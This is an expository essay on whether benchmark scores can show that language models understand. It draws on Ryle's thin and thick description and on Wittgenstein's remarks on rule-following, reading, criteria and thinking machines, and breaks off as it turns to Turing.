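# Whether Behavioural Tests Can Show That Language Models Understand

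## What is being asked, and what a test records

To test a language model, researchers give it a set of questions, count the outputs that match an answer key, and publish the count. Often they also claim that the model understands the subject of the questions, or understands it better than last year's model did. Whether the count supports that claim depends on what the test measures and on what understanding is, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

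A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight, and training adjusts these weights in small steps until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain how this works with text. The network takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", a trained network might give "be" the highest probability. To generate longer passages, the program adds a token to the sequence and runs the network again on the result.

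This first round of training, often on trillions of words of text, produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then turn it into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked. People use "language model" to mean either the network alone or the chatbot or agent that developers build on it.

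A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have equalled or passed human scores on benchmarks of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics, programming and professional examinations. Some benchmarks are presented as tests of understanding. *Machine understanding* (2026), a review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues from philosophy, psychology and computer science, mentions SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. The SuperGLUE leaderboard lists numerical scores and purports to compare systems' ability to understand texts and reason about them.

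### One item under three descriptions

In an invented example, a tester gives a chatbot this multiple-choice question: "A guest comes in out of the rain. The host says, 'The kettle's on.' What does the host mean?" The options are (A) the kitchen is dangerous, (B) the host is proud of the kettle, (C) the host is offering the guest a cup of tea, and (D) the guest should switch the kettle off. The chatbot outputs the letter C, which matches the answer key, so the scoring program adds a point.

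A neutral description describes a system's output, whether sounds, movements or text, without using any concept of meaning, belief or purpose. "The system produced the string C" is one example. "The string matches the key" is another, since a program can establish it by comparing two characters. A thin test is one whose record consists of such descriptions, and nearly every benchmark with a fixed key is a thin test. A neutral description implies nothing about other occasions. Chatbots commonly choose their tokens with some randomness, so one that produced C today may produce B tomorrow, and the description of today's output will still be true.

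"The chatbot answered correctly" is already an intentional description, because answering is something one does to a question. A rubber stamp that prints C on every sheet will match the key about a quarter of the time, but it answers nothing. A bored pupil who writes C on every line has answered, though badly, because he knows what a question is and could have replied to this one. Calling a system's output an answer therefore carries a loose commitment about other occasions: that the output depends in some way on what the tester asked, or that something, such as boredom, explains why this time it did not. It does not imply that the system will get the next item right, since guessers also give correct answers.

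"The chatbot grasped that the host was offering tea" is a thick claim and implies much more. Someone who has grasped the offer will know that a guest who replies "I've just had one, thanks" has declined it. They will find it odd if the guest says "So it is" and sits down. They will not take the same words as an offer when the host says them to an electrician tracing a fault, and they will probably recognise "There's coffee in the pot" as a similar remark. A person can miss any one of these, through tiredness or because customs differ where she grew up, and still have grasped the offer. The item tested none of these abilities, and nobody could list them all, but if a system failed at nearly all of them, most people would withdraw the claim.

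Concluding "it understands" from the score therefore requires two inferences, first that the string is an answer, and second that the answer reflects a grasp of what the host meant. A longer benchmark helps with the second, because more items sample more of the occasions that the thick claim covers. It is less clear whether more items also help with the first, and the philosophical views differ on this, among other points.

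### Thin and thick description

The words "thin" and "thick" come from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who applied them to descriptions in two essays of the late 1960s. Ludwig Wittgenstein had earlier contrasted behaviour described neutrally with behaviour described as meaning or intending something. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made Ryle's example famous by retelling it in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973). Two boys rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A camera would record the same movement, but the winker acts deliberately, addressing a particular person and conveying a particular message through a shared code, without the others present knowing. A third boy contracts his eyelid to make fun of the wink, and if he is unsure of his talent, he may first practise at home before a mirror. The thin description,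 "rapidly contracting his right eyelid", fits every case. An observer needs a thick description to say whether a boy is twitching, winking, mocking the wink or rehearsing.

Ryle insisted that a person who winks by contracting his eyelid does one thing, not two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* quotes his case of a statesman who signs a peace treaty. The statesman does much more than write the seven letters of his surname, but he does not do more things, since he ends the war by writing the letters. Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, reconstructs the grammar behind the point. Some verbs name an action that a person can perform outright, such as lowering one's arms. Others, which Ryle called adverbial, apply only when another verb specifies what the person did. An officer cannot order a soldier simply to obey. He has to order something specific, such as that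 the soldier lower his arms, and the soldier obeys by lowering them, with no second task to carry out.

"Answer" looks like a verb of this adverbial kind, because people always answer by doing something else, such as writing a letter, nodding or speaking. If the chatbot did answer the kettle item, it did so by outputting C, and nothing further need have happened. Dismissing this because "it only output a letter" is therefore too quick, just like objecting that the statesman only wrote his name. Millière and Buckner describe a related error, the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict them. They point out that later training optimises the model for other things, and that a training objective doesn't completely describe the system it produced. It is just as weak to infer that the chatbot answered because it output the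 letter a pupil would circle. A thick description is usually true of a pupil who circles C, but a twitch and a wink look alike, so the resemblance doesn't show that the same description is true of the chatbot.

Geertz took over Ryle's phrase "thick description" and changed its use, which has caused some confusion. His example is an informant's story about Morocco in 1912. Robbers attacked a trader named Cohen, who then collected a flock of sheep as compensation under a traditional pact. The French authorities took him for a spy and confiscated the sheep. Jewish, Berber and French participants each saw the affair differently, and Geertz concluded that ethnographers' data are already constructions of other people's constructions. Descombes objects that this gives up the idea of description. For Ryle, a thick description adds information to a thin description of the same event, and it can be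 false. If the facts can't correct the ethnographer's version of events, it is no longer a description. The dispute over language models needs the phrase in Ryle's sense, at least to begin with, because people who argue about whether the chatbot grasped the offer mostly suppose that one side is wrong.

Moral philosophers use "thick" differently from Ryle. They call courage and cruelty "thick concepts" because calling an act courageous or cruel both describes it and expresses approval or disapproval. "Understands" may carry a little praise, but that has no bearing on whether it is thick in Ryle's sense. "Misread the question", for example, is a thick description in his sense but not a compliment.

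Wittgenstein's pupil Elizabeth Anscombe argued that a single action has many descriptions, and that a person may know he is doing it under one but not another. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame, reprints her example of a man sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. These all describe the same action, but he may not know that the plank is Smith's. Anscombe's test is whether the question "Why?", in a certain sense, applies to the action under a given description. If the man replies that he did not know he was doing that, the question does not apply, and the act was not intentional under that description. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father.

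The kettle item shows that an action can be intentional under a thin description without being intentional under a thicker one. A pupil with no English might circle C on purpose because he likes the letter, and so pick out the offer of tea without knowing it. For the chatbot, "Why did it output C?" always has some kind of answer. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes a request for causes (why did the lights go out? a fuse blew) from a request for someone's reasons (why did he leave the lecture? he needed coffee). The weights and the input supply a cause. Whether the request for reasons applies to a chatbot at all is a large part of what people dispute. Asking the chatbot cannot settle this, because it will produce a sentence beginning with "because" and someone will still have to decide whether that sentence gives a reason.

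### Constituting understanding, or being evidence of it

Suppose the chatbot scores 91 out of 100 on items like the kettle one. Two people can agree about every output and still disagree about how the score relates to understanding. One thinks that performing like this constitutes understanding such remarks. The other thinks the performance is evidence of something further, as a fever is evidence of an infection. A discovery about how the chatbot produced its outputs could overturn the verdict only on the second, evidential reading. Chen and colleagues complain that work on AI often leaves it unclear which of the two readings a researcher has in mind.

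They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP retrieves the distance from a table of actual observations. EQUATION computes it from Newton's laws as d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, which affects the observations, so on one assessment LOOK-UP gets 83% of the inputs right and EQUATION 76%. A scientist they call Dr Benchmark holds that performance at least partly constitutes understanding, so LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Another, Dr Decode, treats performance only as indirect evidence of understanding. She prefers EQUATION because it captures how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP only stores a list.

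The example supports Dr Decode less than it seems to, though most readers will side with her. If both programs are asked about 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. Someone who thinks that understanding is an ability, whatever goes on inside, can therefore prefer EQUATION too, because its ability extends to new cases. Chen and colleagues grant this. They add that researchers almost never claim that a system understands only the listed problems. Researchers claim general reasoning, for example, from results on a few hundred items, so the 83% and the 76% are only samples from a much wider range of possible performance. On nearly any view, then, a benchmark score is evidence of something else, either a wider ability or an inner structure, and only someone who equates understanding with the score itself can treat it as conclusive.

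Millière and Buckner describe how test results can mislead, using cognitive science's distinction between performance (what a system does on a task) and competence (the underlying capacity). A model may succeed because the test items, or close relatives of them, were in its training text. It may also rely on a pattern that happens to go with the right answer. If the correct option in the kettle items had tended to be the longest, a system could have scored well by choosing the longest option. A model may also fail despite having the competence. For example, a chatbot that outputs "she's offering tea" gets no point if the scoring program expects a single letter.

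The same score may also support different conclusions about different test-takers. When a law graduate passes the bar examination, examiners infer that she understands enough law to practise. This inference is reasonable because people who score highly usually have relevant knowledge and experience and can handle new cases. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 scored within the top 10% on that examination. GPT-4 had no experience of legal practice, and its score might not reflect the ability to handle new cases that a high score usually indicates in people. They argue that an inference developed for people needs separate justification before anyone applies it to a machine, but they do not conclude that GPT-4 lacked legal understanding.

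Their remedy starts by treating every such claim as an answer to the question "Does S understand T?" and asking whoever makes the claim to state what S and T are. S might be a class of systems, such as all language models of a certain design, or one trained model, or that model together with a search engine or the person prompting it. A chatbot that its maker presents as a single model may send different questions to different models, which makes S harder to identify. In the kettle case, T could be the word "kettle", this one remark, indirect offers in general, or English. The claimant should then state what they mean by understanding, including whether it requires a particular history or conscious experience, and check whether the evidence bears on it. If the claim goes beyond the evidence, the claimant must narrow S or T. A hundred items like the kettle one, put to one version of one chatbot,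 might support the claim that this version can pick out indirect offers from among four options, but they would fall far short of showing that language models understand English.

Chen and colleagues do not choose among accounts of understanding, and naming S and T does not settle which account is right. There are four competing views of what a test record can support. The first is that a system understands if it responds aptly across a wide and unpredictable range of questions, whatever is inside it. The second, which descends from Wittgenstein, is that an output counts as an answer, or as a sign of understanding, only in the context of the history, practices and later conduct that make it one. The third is that no behaviour is enough, since a machine could in principle produce every right reply by looking it up, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. The fourth comes from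 the theory of testing, and its defenders set the general question aside. They hold that if researchers can show that a test measures the property they say it measures, which psychologists call construct validity, then a score supports a claim about that property, within stated limits.

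## Wittgenstein on behaviour and understanding

The second of these views comes from the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian who taught philosophy at Cambridge. McGinn (1997), in *Wittgenstein and the Philosophical Investigations*, describes how Wittgenstein gave up trying to state the essence of language in a theory and instead tried to clear up philosophical confusions by looking at how people use words in everyday life. So in *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) invents small scenes, many of them lessons, and asks what an onlooker would say about them and what would justify saying it. He does not define understanding. The posthumous book consists of numbered remarks, many of them exchanges with an imagined objector, so a sentence in quotation marks may state a view he is about to question. Older editions add a "Part II", but in the 2009 edition the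 editors, P. M. S. Hacker and Joachim Schulte, give it a separate title and warn that, unlike the rest, it is work in progress.

### The pupil and the number series

The best-known lesson begins at remark 143. A teacher wants a pupil to write series of signs according to a rule, starting with the natural numbers. He first guides the pupil's hand, then the pupil has to copy the figures alone. If the pupil writes them at random, communication stops. If he writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, an onlooker is almost tempted to say that he has understood wrongly. Wittgenstein adds that there is no sharp line between random and systematic mistakes. Even the judgement that the pupil misunderstood therefore depends on a pattern across many figures, since a single wrong figure looks the same in both cases.

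If the pupil gets the series right and carries on through the tens by himself, how far must he go before the teacher may say that he has mastered the system? Wittgenstein answers that nobody can state a limit. The pupil has to succeed often, not just once in a hundred attempts, but the hundredth place is no more a threshold than the ninetieth. A reader might, like the objector in the book, take this as a point about sample size, with a longer run being better evidence of something still unobserved. The objector says that continuing the series to this or that number is only applying one's understanding, and that the understanding itself is a state from which the correct use comes.

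In reply, Wittgenstein suggests that the objector has in mind something like deriving a series from its algebraic formula. But people can apply a formula in more than one way. If the pupil has a second formula for applying the first, he could apply that one in more than one way too. To find out whether he understands the formula in his head, the teacher again has to look at what he does with it.

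Remark 151 takes up the moment when someone suddenly understands. A writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B watches, and B exclaims "Now I can go on!" Wittgenstein lists several things that may have happened:

- B tried out formulae, hit on aₙ = n² + n − 1 when A had written 19, and saw the next number confirm it.
- B asked himself for the differences and found 4, 6, 8, 10.
- B recognised the series as one he knew.
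- B said nothing and simply wrote the next number, perhaps with a feeling of "that's easy".

Understanding the series does not consist in any of these. B can understand without any particular one of them, and the formula might occur to someone who could not use it. Wittgenstein also doubts that understanding is a further process hidden behind them all. He asks why something should be the understanding just because it happened in every case, and how the process could have been hidden from B, who said "Now I understand" because he understood.

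Wittgenstein proposes that if anything behind the formula justifies B in saying that he can go on, it is the circumstances, such as his having learnt algebra and used such formulae before. A small child who had picked up the same string of letters from a classroom poster might say it at the same moment, with the same start of pleasure, but would not be justified in saying that he could go on. Wittgenstein compares "Now I know how to go on" to a signal, and says that others judge whether B used it rightly by what he goes on to do. He does not treat later success as the only test. If B hesitates and gets stuck, people will sometimes say that he was wrong and sometimes that he could have gone on then but no longer can, depending on the case.

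This is the background to his remark that understanding is not a mental process, which is easy to misread as a denial that anything goes on in people's heads. His argument for the remark is partly grammatical. A person can say that he has been in pain continuously since yesterday, or that the pain has lessened or stopped. He can also say that he has understood a word since yesterday, but "continuously" sounds odd there, and so does asking when he stopped understanding it. The grammar of "understands", he writes, is close to that of "can" and "is able to", as when someone has mastered a technique. He grants that a state of some apparatus, perhaps the brain, may be used to explain what a person knows. But he says there should then be two criteria for being in that state, one of which is knowledge of how the apparatus is built, apart from what it does. Nobody relies on that knowledge when saying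 that a child knows the alphabet.

In remark 185 the same pupil learns to write series at orders of the form "+n". He has done exercises and passed tests on numbers up to 1000. The teacher then tells him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, he answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the examples is no use, because he already thinks he is following them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as others would understand "Add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Wittgenstein compares the pupil to someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking along it from fingertip to wrist.

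The pupil's answers up to 1000 were all correct, and they could not have shown that his rule differed from the teacher's, because the two rules agree on all those numbers. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from passages like this one the sceptical conclusion that no fact about what a person has done or thought settles which rule he was following. Wittgenstein himself states the paradox that any course of action can be made out to accord with a rule, but he calls it a misunderstanding. It arises if one supposes that grasping a rule always means interpreting it, because each interpretation would then need another to support it. He replies that there is a way of grasping a rule that consists in following it or going against it in actual cases, and that following a rule is a practice. For example, a person goes by a signpost only where people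 regularly use signposts. On this reading, the teacher was justified in saying at 1000 that the pupil had mastered the series, but has to withdraw the claim at 1004.

### Reading and the reading-machine

Wittgenstein next examines reading, by which he means only saying aloud what is written, whether or not one understands it. A beginner spells out some words, guesses others from the context, and may know parts of the passage by heart. His teacher says that he is not really reading the words he guesses or remembers. Yet when the beginner says one of the printed words, his conscious experience may be the same as a practised reader's. People then want to say that two different mechanisms must be at work, if not in consciousness then in the brain. Wittgenstein replies that these mechanisms are only hypotheses, models for explaining and summing up what one observes.

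Wittgenstein imagines people, or creatures of some other kind, trained to serve as reading-machines. An untrained pupil sees a written word and makes a sound that happens to be roughly right. A bystander says "He is reading", but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil keeps responding correctly to further words, and after a while the teacher says "Now he can read!" One might then ask whether the teacher was wrong about the first word, and which word the pupil read first. Wittgenstein says that the second question makes no sense here unless someone lays down a definition, such as the first of the first fifty words that he reads correctly. The change was in the pupil's behaviour as a whole, and no particular word marked its start.

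He then mentions a different kind of reading-machine, one that turns marks into sounds as a pianola does. One could say that this machine began to read only when someone had connected certain parts by wires, so the question of which word it read first would have an answer. He does not object to this use of "read", which depends on the machine's connections, but the test for a living pupil is how the pupil reacts to written signs.

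A special feeling does not distinguish reading from not reading either. A man who has learnt a Russian sentence by heart, and recites it while looking at the Cyrillic letters, knows that he is pretending to read and may feel like a cheat. But a drug might give a fluent reader the feeling of reciting while he reads aloud a text he has never seen, and Wittgenstein plainly expects everyone to agree that he is reading. Another man, also drugged, looks at marks that belong to no alphabet and utters sounds for them with every outward sign of reading. Some people would call this reading and others would not. But suppose he reads five of the marks as A B O V E, reads E V O B A when shown them in reverse order, and keeps to the same values in further tests. Wittgenstein says we would then be inclined to say that he was making up an alphabet on the spot and reading by it. Here the tests do settle something,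 by showing how the first performance fits with later ones, without anyone looking inside the man. Wittgenstein concludes more generally that "read" covers a family of cases, and that people apply different criteria for a person's reading in different circumstances.

### Criteria and symptoms

Wittgenstein uses "criterion" as a technical term. In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to pupils in 1933 and 1934, he distinguishes criteria from symptoms with a medical example. Suppose medical science defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, and a doctor is asked why she says a patient has angina. If she replies that she found the bacillus in his blood, she gives the criterion. If she replies that his throat is inflamed, she gives a symptom, which is something that experience has shown to accompany the criterion.

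A symptom is inductive evidence. To establish that an inflamed throat is a symptom of an illness, a researcher has to identify the illness in some other way and find, across many patients, that the two occur together. A criterion cannot be established this way, because it is part of what the researcher means by the illness. Someone who has never heard that a falling barometer goes with rain lacks a fact about the weather, but someone who could not see why continuing a series correctly bears on whether a pupil understands it would not have learnt what "understand" means.

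The line between criteria and symptoms can shift. In the *Blue Book* Wittgenstein concedes that people asked which phenomenon is the criterion and which a symptom could often answer only by making an arbitrary decision. In the *Investigations* he adds that this shifting makes it look as if there were nothing but symptoms. For example, we might say that experience teaches us to expect rain when the barometer falls, and that it also teaches us that it is raining when we feel wet and cold. Because feelings of wet and cold can deceive us, they seem to be only symptoms of rain, as the falling barometer is. But Wittgenstein says that when they do deceive us, it is by definition that the false appearance is one of *rain*. A ground for applying a word can therefore be fallible and still belong to the word's meaning.

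Remark 269 distinguishes three cases, each with its own criteria in a person's behaviour. In the first, he does not understand a word: it means nothing to him, and he can do nothing with it. In the second, he only thinks he understands it, and attaches the wrong meaning to it. In the third, he understands it rightly. The second case is the hardest to detect with a few questions. A man who thinks "fortnight" means ten days will use the word fluently and confidently, in the right sort of sentence, and his mistake will show only when he arrives four days early for an appointment.

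### The same movements in other surroundings

Wittgenstein broadens the "circumstances" of the lesson about the series into what he calls "surroundings", which include what went before, what comes after, and the customs and institutions within which people act. Remark 200 imagines two people from a tribe that has no games, who sit at a board and go through the moves of a game of chess, even with all the thoughts and feelings that usually go with it. Wittgenstein says that if we saw them, we would say they were playing chess. He then imagines that they yell and stamp their feet instead, and that fixed rules could translate the yells and stamps into a game of chess. He asks whether we would still be inclined to say they were playing a game, and what right we would have to say so.

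Wittgenstein answers neither question, and the example proves less than people sometimes claim. It does undermine one argument for the verdict "chess". The yelling pair's sequence maps exactly on to a legal game, but the mapping alone seems a poor reason to say that they are playing. If the mapping does not show that they are playing, it does not show that the pair at the board are either, since that pair merely look more familiar. Both pairs lack the rest of what makes moving a bishop a move, namely teaching the game, playing it day to day and having a list of its rules.

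In remarks 583 and 584, Wittgenstein extends this to states of mind. He asks whether someone could feel ardent hope for one second, whatever came before or after it. He then imagines a man sitting in his room, hoping that a certain person will come and bring him some money, and asks whether one minute of this, cut out of its surroundings, would still be hope. The words the man says to himself would no longer belong to the language, and in other surroundings the institution of money would not exist. Wittgenstein compares this to a coronation. Where gold is the cheapest metal and its gleam is thought vulgar, setting the crown on the king's head would lose its dignity, even though the act would look the same.

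Wittgenstein gives several shorter examples of the same idea. A man can put money from his right hand into his left, then write a deed of gift with his right hand and a receipt with his left, but none of the consequences of a gift follow. A trainer might teach a dog to howl on certain occasions as if it were in pain, but the surroundings needed for the dog to be really simulating pain would still be missing. Someone in a discussion opens his mouth, draws a breath, holds it and lets it out. An observer knows that he wanted to say something and thought better of it, but the same breath in other surroundings would not show this.

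A passage in Part II applies the idea to research. Wittgenstein describes a psychological experiment, including the apparatus, the experimenter's questions, and the subject's actions and replies. He then says that it is a scene in a play and that everything is now different, though the questions and replies could be the same in both cases. Readers of a psychology book take the replies as expressions of something mental, and they seem to presuppose that the subject is not deceiving the experimenter and has not learnt the answers by heart. Wittgenstein doubts that "presuppose" is the right word, because a presupposition implies a doubt and often nobody has one. Many people do have such doubts about a chatbot that may have seen the test items in training, so his reason for questioning the word does not apply in that case.

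### Describing a person's behaviour

In the same part of the book, Wittgenstein says that psychologists observe what people do, and especially what they say, but that what people say is not about behaviour. He says the sentence "I noticed that he was out of humour" reports both the man's behaviour and his state of mind, "not side-by-side, however, but about the one via the other". He compares it to "The sky looks threatening", which is about both the present and the future. In another example, a doctor asks how a patient feels, and the nurse replies that he is groaning. She has reported his behaviour, but she and the doctor may go straight on to giving him more painkiller without first asking whether the groans are genuine.

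Somebody could also describe the man's behaviour that afternoon by measuring how many millimetres his mouth turned down and the pitch and length of the sounds he made. Wittgenstein points out in remark 285 that people do not describe faces that way, and that a person can imitate someone's expression without seeing his own face in a mirror. In practice, the measurements are no more basic than the ordinary description, and most observers would find "he looked sulky" much easier to report.

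In remark 420, Wittgenstein asks the reader to imagine that the people around him are automata, without consciousness, though they behave as usual. Alone in a room, the reader can do this, and will picture people going about their business with fixed looks, as if in a trance. Wittgenstein then tells him to try it in the street, and to say to himself that the children over there are mere automata. Either the words will become meaningless or he will give himself an uncanny feeling. Wittgenstein compares seeing people as automata to seeing the crosspieces of a window as a swastika, which is possible but takes effort and doesn't change the window. In Part II he writes that his attitude towards a friend is an attitude towards a soul, and that he is not of the *opinion* that the friend has one.

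These remarks describe how people treat one another. A sceptic can accept the description and still ask whether people are justified in treating one another this way. Wittgenstein tries to make her doubt seem pointless rather than prove it wrong. This works better for doubts about children in the street than it would for doubts about a stranger kind of case.

### Whether this is behaviourism

Readers have often taken all this for behaviourism, a name that covers several doctrines. Methodological behaviourism is the rule that psychologists should study only what they can observe. Logical behaviourism is the claim that statements about a person's mind mean the same as statements about what that person does or would do, so that one can translate the first into the second. In *Remarks on Ludwig Wittgenstein and Behaviourism*, Byrne (2009) takes from Hans-Johann Glock three points on which the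 later Wittgenstein comes close to logical behaviourism. Wittgenstein rejects the picture of the mind as a private realm that only its owner can know. He holds that children learn language through training, which builds on their natural reactions. He also thinks that ascribing thoughts and feelings to other people is logically connected with their behaviour.

Byrne thinks these are not enough to make Wittgenstein a behaviourist, and the text supports her. Remark 244 suggests one way children may learn the word "pain". A child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and later sentences to use instead. An objector concludes that "pain" really means crying. "On the contrary," Wittgenstein replies, the words replace the crying and do not describe it. If "I'm in pain" replaces a cry, it does not report crying, so it does not mean the same as a statement about crying.

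In remark 304 the objector asks Wittgenstein to admit that there is a difference between pain-behaviour with pain and pain-behaviour without it, and he answers that no difference could be greater. In remark 281 the objector suspects him of holding that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. He replies that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, is blind, is conscious or unconscious. This is a condition on the kind of being the words can apply to, so a man who keeps a straight face during a toothache still meets it, because he is the kind of being that groans. A stone does not meet it, and Wittgenstein finds it hard to see how anyone could get the idea of ascribing a sensation to one. He says this difficulty disappears as soon as we look at a wriggling fly.

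In remark 308, Wittgenstein explains how the dispute arises. People speak of mental processes and states and leave their nature undecided, thinking that perhaps they will know more some day. He calls this innocent-looking step the decisive move in the conjuring trick, because it already models remembering or understanding on a process that somebody might get to know better. When the model fails, the only choice seems to be to deny the process, and then one seems to have denied that anybody remembers anything. Byrne instead takes Wittgenstein to be admitting, up to a point, that there is more to learn, and suggests that the processes he called uncomprehended are the attention, memory and reasoning that cognitive psychology now studies. Her reading is hard to reconcile with the remark, in which "perhaps we shall know more" is the step he is warning against. He did not object to research on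 the brain, but he doubted that anyone would learn from its findings what the word "understand" means.

In *Operationalism and Ordinary Language* (1965), Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor renewed the charge that Wittgenstein was a logical behaviourist, though in a weaker sense, because he thinks that the meanings of words, and not just experience, link some behaviour to mental states. They saw no need for such a link. They argued that people ascribe beliefs and pains roughly as physicists posit particles, because doing so best explains what they observe, and that children learn the words for mental states as parts of a web of connected explanations. A follower of Wittgenstein will answer that a hypothesis must mean something before anyone can test it, and will ask how "he understands" got its meaning if no behaviour counts in its favour by virtue of meaning. Chihara and Fodor answer that the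 meaning comes from the web as a whole. Their account is probably the most serious rival to Wittgenstein's account of criteria, since it too treats behaviour as evidence and also leaves room for discoveries about what produces the behaviour.

### How strong a ground a criterion is

Even sympathetic readers disagree about how much a satisfied criterion establishes. Norman Malcolm gave an early answer in his 1954 review of the *Investigations*. He argued that the behaviour that serves as a criterion of pain does not logically imply pain, because a man who is writhing may be rehearsing for a play or acting under hypnosis. Nobody could list every such exception, so the criterion cannot be turned into a definition. But Malcolm held that in the right surroundings the criterion puts the matter beyond question, and further doubt makes no sense.

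Hacker, in *Insight and Illusion* (1972), and Gordon Baker, in *Criteria: A New Foundation for Semantics* (1974), developed the idea into a general account of evidence. If C is a criterion for P, then C supports P as a matter of meaning but does not entail it, and further facts can defeat the support. Suppose that a pupil writes out the "+2" series without a mistake. His teacher has good grounds for saying that he understands it. She loses those grounds when she finds a sheet of answers under his desk, and regains them when she learns that he worked out the answers himself the night before. She needs no statistics about pupils with answer sheets to make these judgements.

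John McDowell objected to this in *Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge* (1982). If a person in pain and a skilful pretender can satisfy the criterion equally well, then the observer has the same things to go on in both cases, and for all she knows the man is pretending. McDowell asked how she could then know that he is in pain. He proposed that pretence only makes it *look* as if the criteria are satisfied. When the man really is in pain, she sees that he is in pain. His wincing expresses the pain, and she does not infer a mind from something neutral, such as the movement of facial muscles.

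McDowell's account fits the nurse and the doctor well, because they do not infer pain from a premise about what such sounds usually indicate. Baker and Hacker's account fits the reading lessons better, where an onlooker says something different after fifty words than after one. McDowell's view also has a practical drawback. An observer who has been fooled cannot tell that she has been, so she must look for further facts to find out, as Baker and Hacker's observer does.

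### Two descriptions, and the doubtful case

Later philosophers, not Wittgenstein, contrast "neutral" with "intentional" description in those terms, and "neutral" is the word for the starting point that McDowell rejects. The two words conveniently summarise the difference between moving a piece of wood and playing chess, or between making a sound and groaning. But they also suggest two complete layers, with the neutral one underneath, and McDowell would say that this picture is the mistake.

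In a doubtful case, the intentional description can seem to assume what is in dispute. If two people disagree about whether a creature asks questions, one of them cannot settle the matter by pointing out that the creature just asked one. The neutral description at least gives them something to agree on. This difficulty arises with new kinds of things but hardly ever with human beings. Describing a patient as groaning assumes that he is the kind of thing that can be in pain, which is harmless because nobody seriously disputes it.

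The objection is sound as far as it goes, and Wittgenstein partly anticipates it. In remark 142 he says that people know without doubt what to say only in normal cases, and that the more abnormal the case, the more doubtful it becomes. In remark 207 he describes a country whose people go about the usual human activities and apparently speak a language. An explorer who tries to learn it finds no regular connection between their sounds and their actions. Yet the sounds matter, because if someone gags one of these people, his actions fall into confusion. Wittgenstein asks whether they have orders and reports, and answers that there is not enough regularity for us to call it language. He reaches this verdict by looking at how the sounds are connected with everything else these people do, without assuming that they are speaking or merely listing the noises they make.

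The two sides can use the contrast without prejudging the answer by starting from the neutral record and asking what else would have to be true for the intentional description to fit, as the experimenter did with the man who read E V O B A. They will often agree on these conditions. But the method will not settle every case, because they may disagree about which surroundings matter, and the neutral record cannot resolve that disagreement.

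### Whether a machine could think

Wittgenstein wrote only briefly about machines, among them the pianola and the gramophone. In the *Blue Book* he considers the question "Is it possible for a machine to think?" and says the trouble is that "a machine thinks" seems "somehow nonsensical", as if one had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. He contrasts this with asking, a hundred years earlier, whether a machine could liquefy a gas, because the trouble is not that we have yet to find a machine that could do the job. He returns to the question in remarks 359 and 360 of the *Investigations*. When an objector insists that a machine surely cannot think, Wittgenstein replies that this is not an empirical statement. According to him, we say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks, and he adds that we also say it of dolls and no doubt of spirits.

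On the strictest reading, the grammar of "think" rules out any future thinking machine, just as no discovery about arithmetic could give the number 3 a colour. Wittgenstein's comparison with the number supports this reading, but the *Blue Book* says only that the sentence "A machine thinks" *seems* nonsensical. A remark about how people use a word also describes their current use, which can change.

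A more generous reading starts from the phrase "what is like one". A machine that behaved enough like a human being would meet the condition in remark 281, and the word would apply to it. Wittgenstein supports this reading in remark 359, where he observes that the human body comes as close as possible to being a thinking machine. But he does not say in which respects the machine has to be like us. His examples are bodily and social: a face, a wriggling fly, people one meets in the street. A device that resembled a person only in the sentences it produced would be like one in a single respect, though an important one. He denies that a parrot or a gramophone speaks to itself, because we say this only of someone who can speak in the ordinary sense.

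Wittgenstein can also be read as leaving the matter unsettled. He ends remark 360 by telling the reader to look at the word "to think" as a tool, and people put tools to new uses. When children say that their dolls are in pain, he calls this a secondary use of the concept, one that depends on the ordinary use. He also accepted that "read" could apply to a mechanism, the pianola, by a different standard from the one for pupils. On this reading, if people began to speak of thinking machines, the useful question would be what they were doing with the word and how much of its old use they kept.

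Nyiri, in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, calls the later philosophy antimentalist and traces it to a breakthrough in 1930 and 1931. He quotes a notebook entry of June 1930, "Thinking is the use of symbols", and a later one in which Wittgenstein says that thought must be something quite pedestrian. These remarks seem to support the idea that machines can think, since they remove the mysterious inner medium that a machine might have lacked. But they depend heavily on what "use" means, and by the time of the *Investigations* using a symbol involves training, custom and a life in which the symbol has a function. In remark 454 Wittgenstein asks how a drawn arrow points, and answers that it does so only in the application that a living being makes of it. He adds that this pointing is no hocus-pocus that only the soul can perform.

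## The view that sufficiently rich behaviour is enough

Alan Turing attended Wittgenstein's lectures at Cambridge in 1939. Both men thought the question "Can machines think?" was flawed as worded. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing called it too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game.

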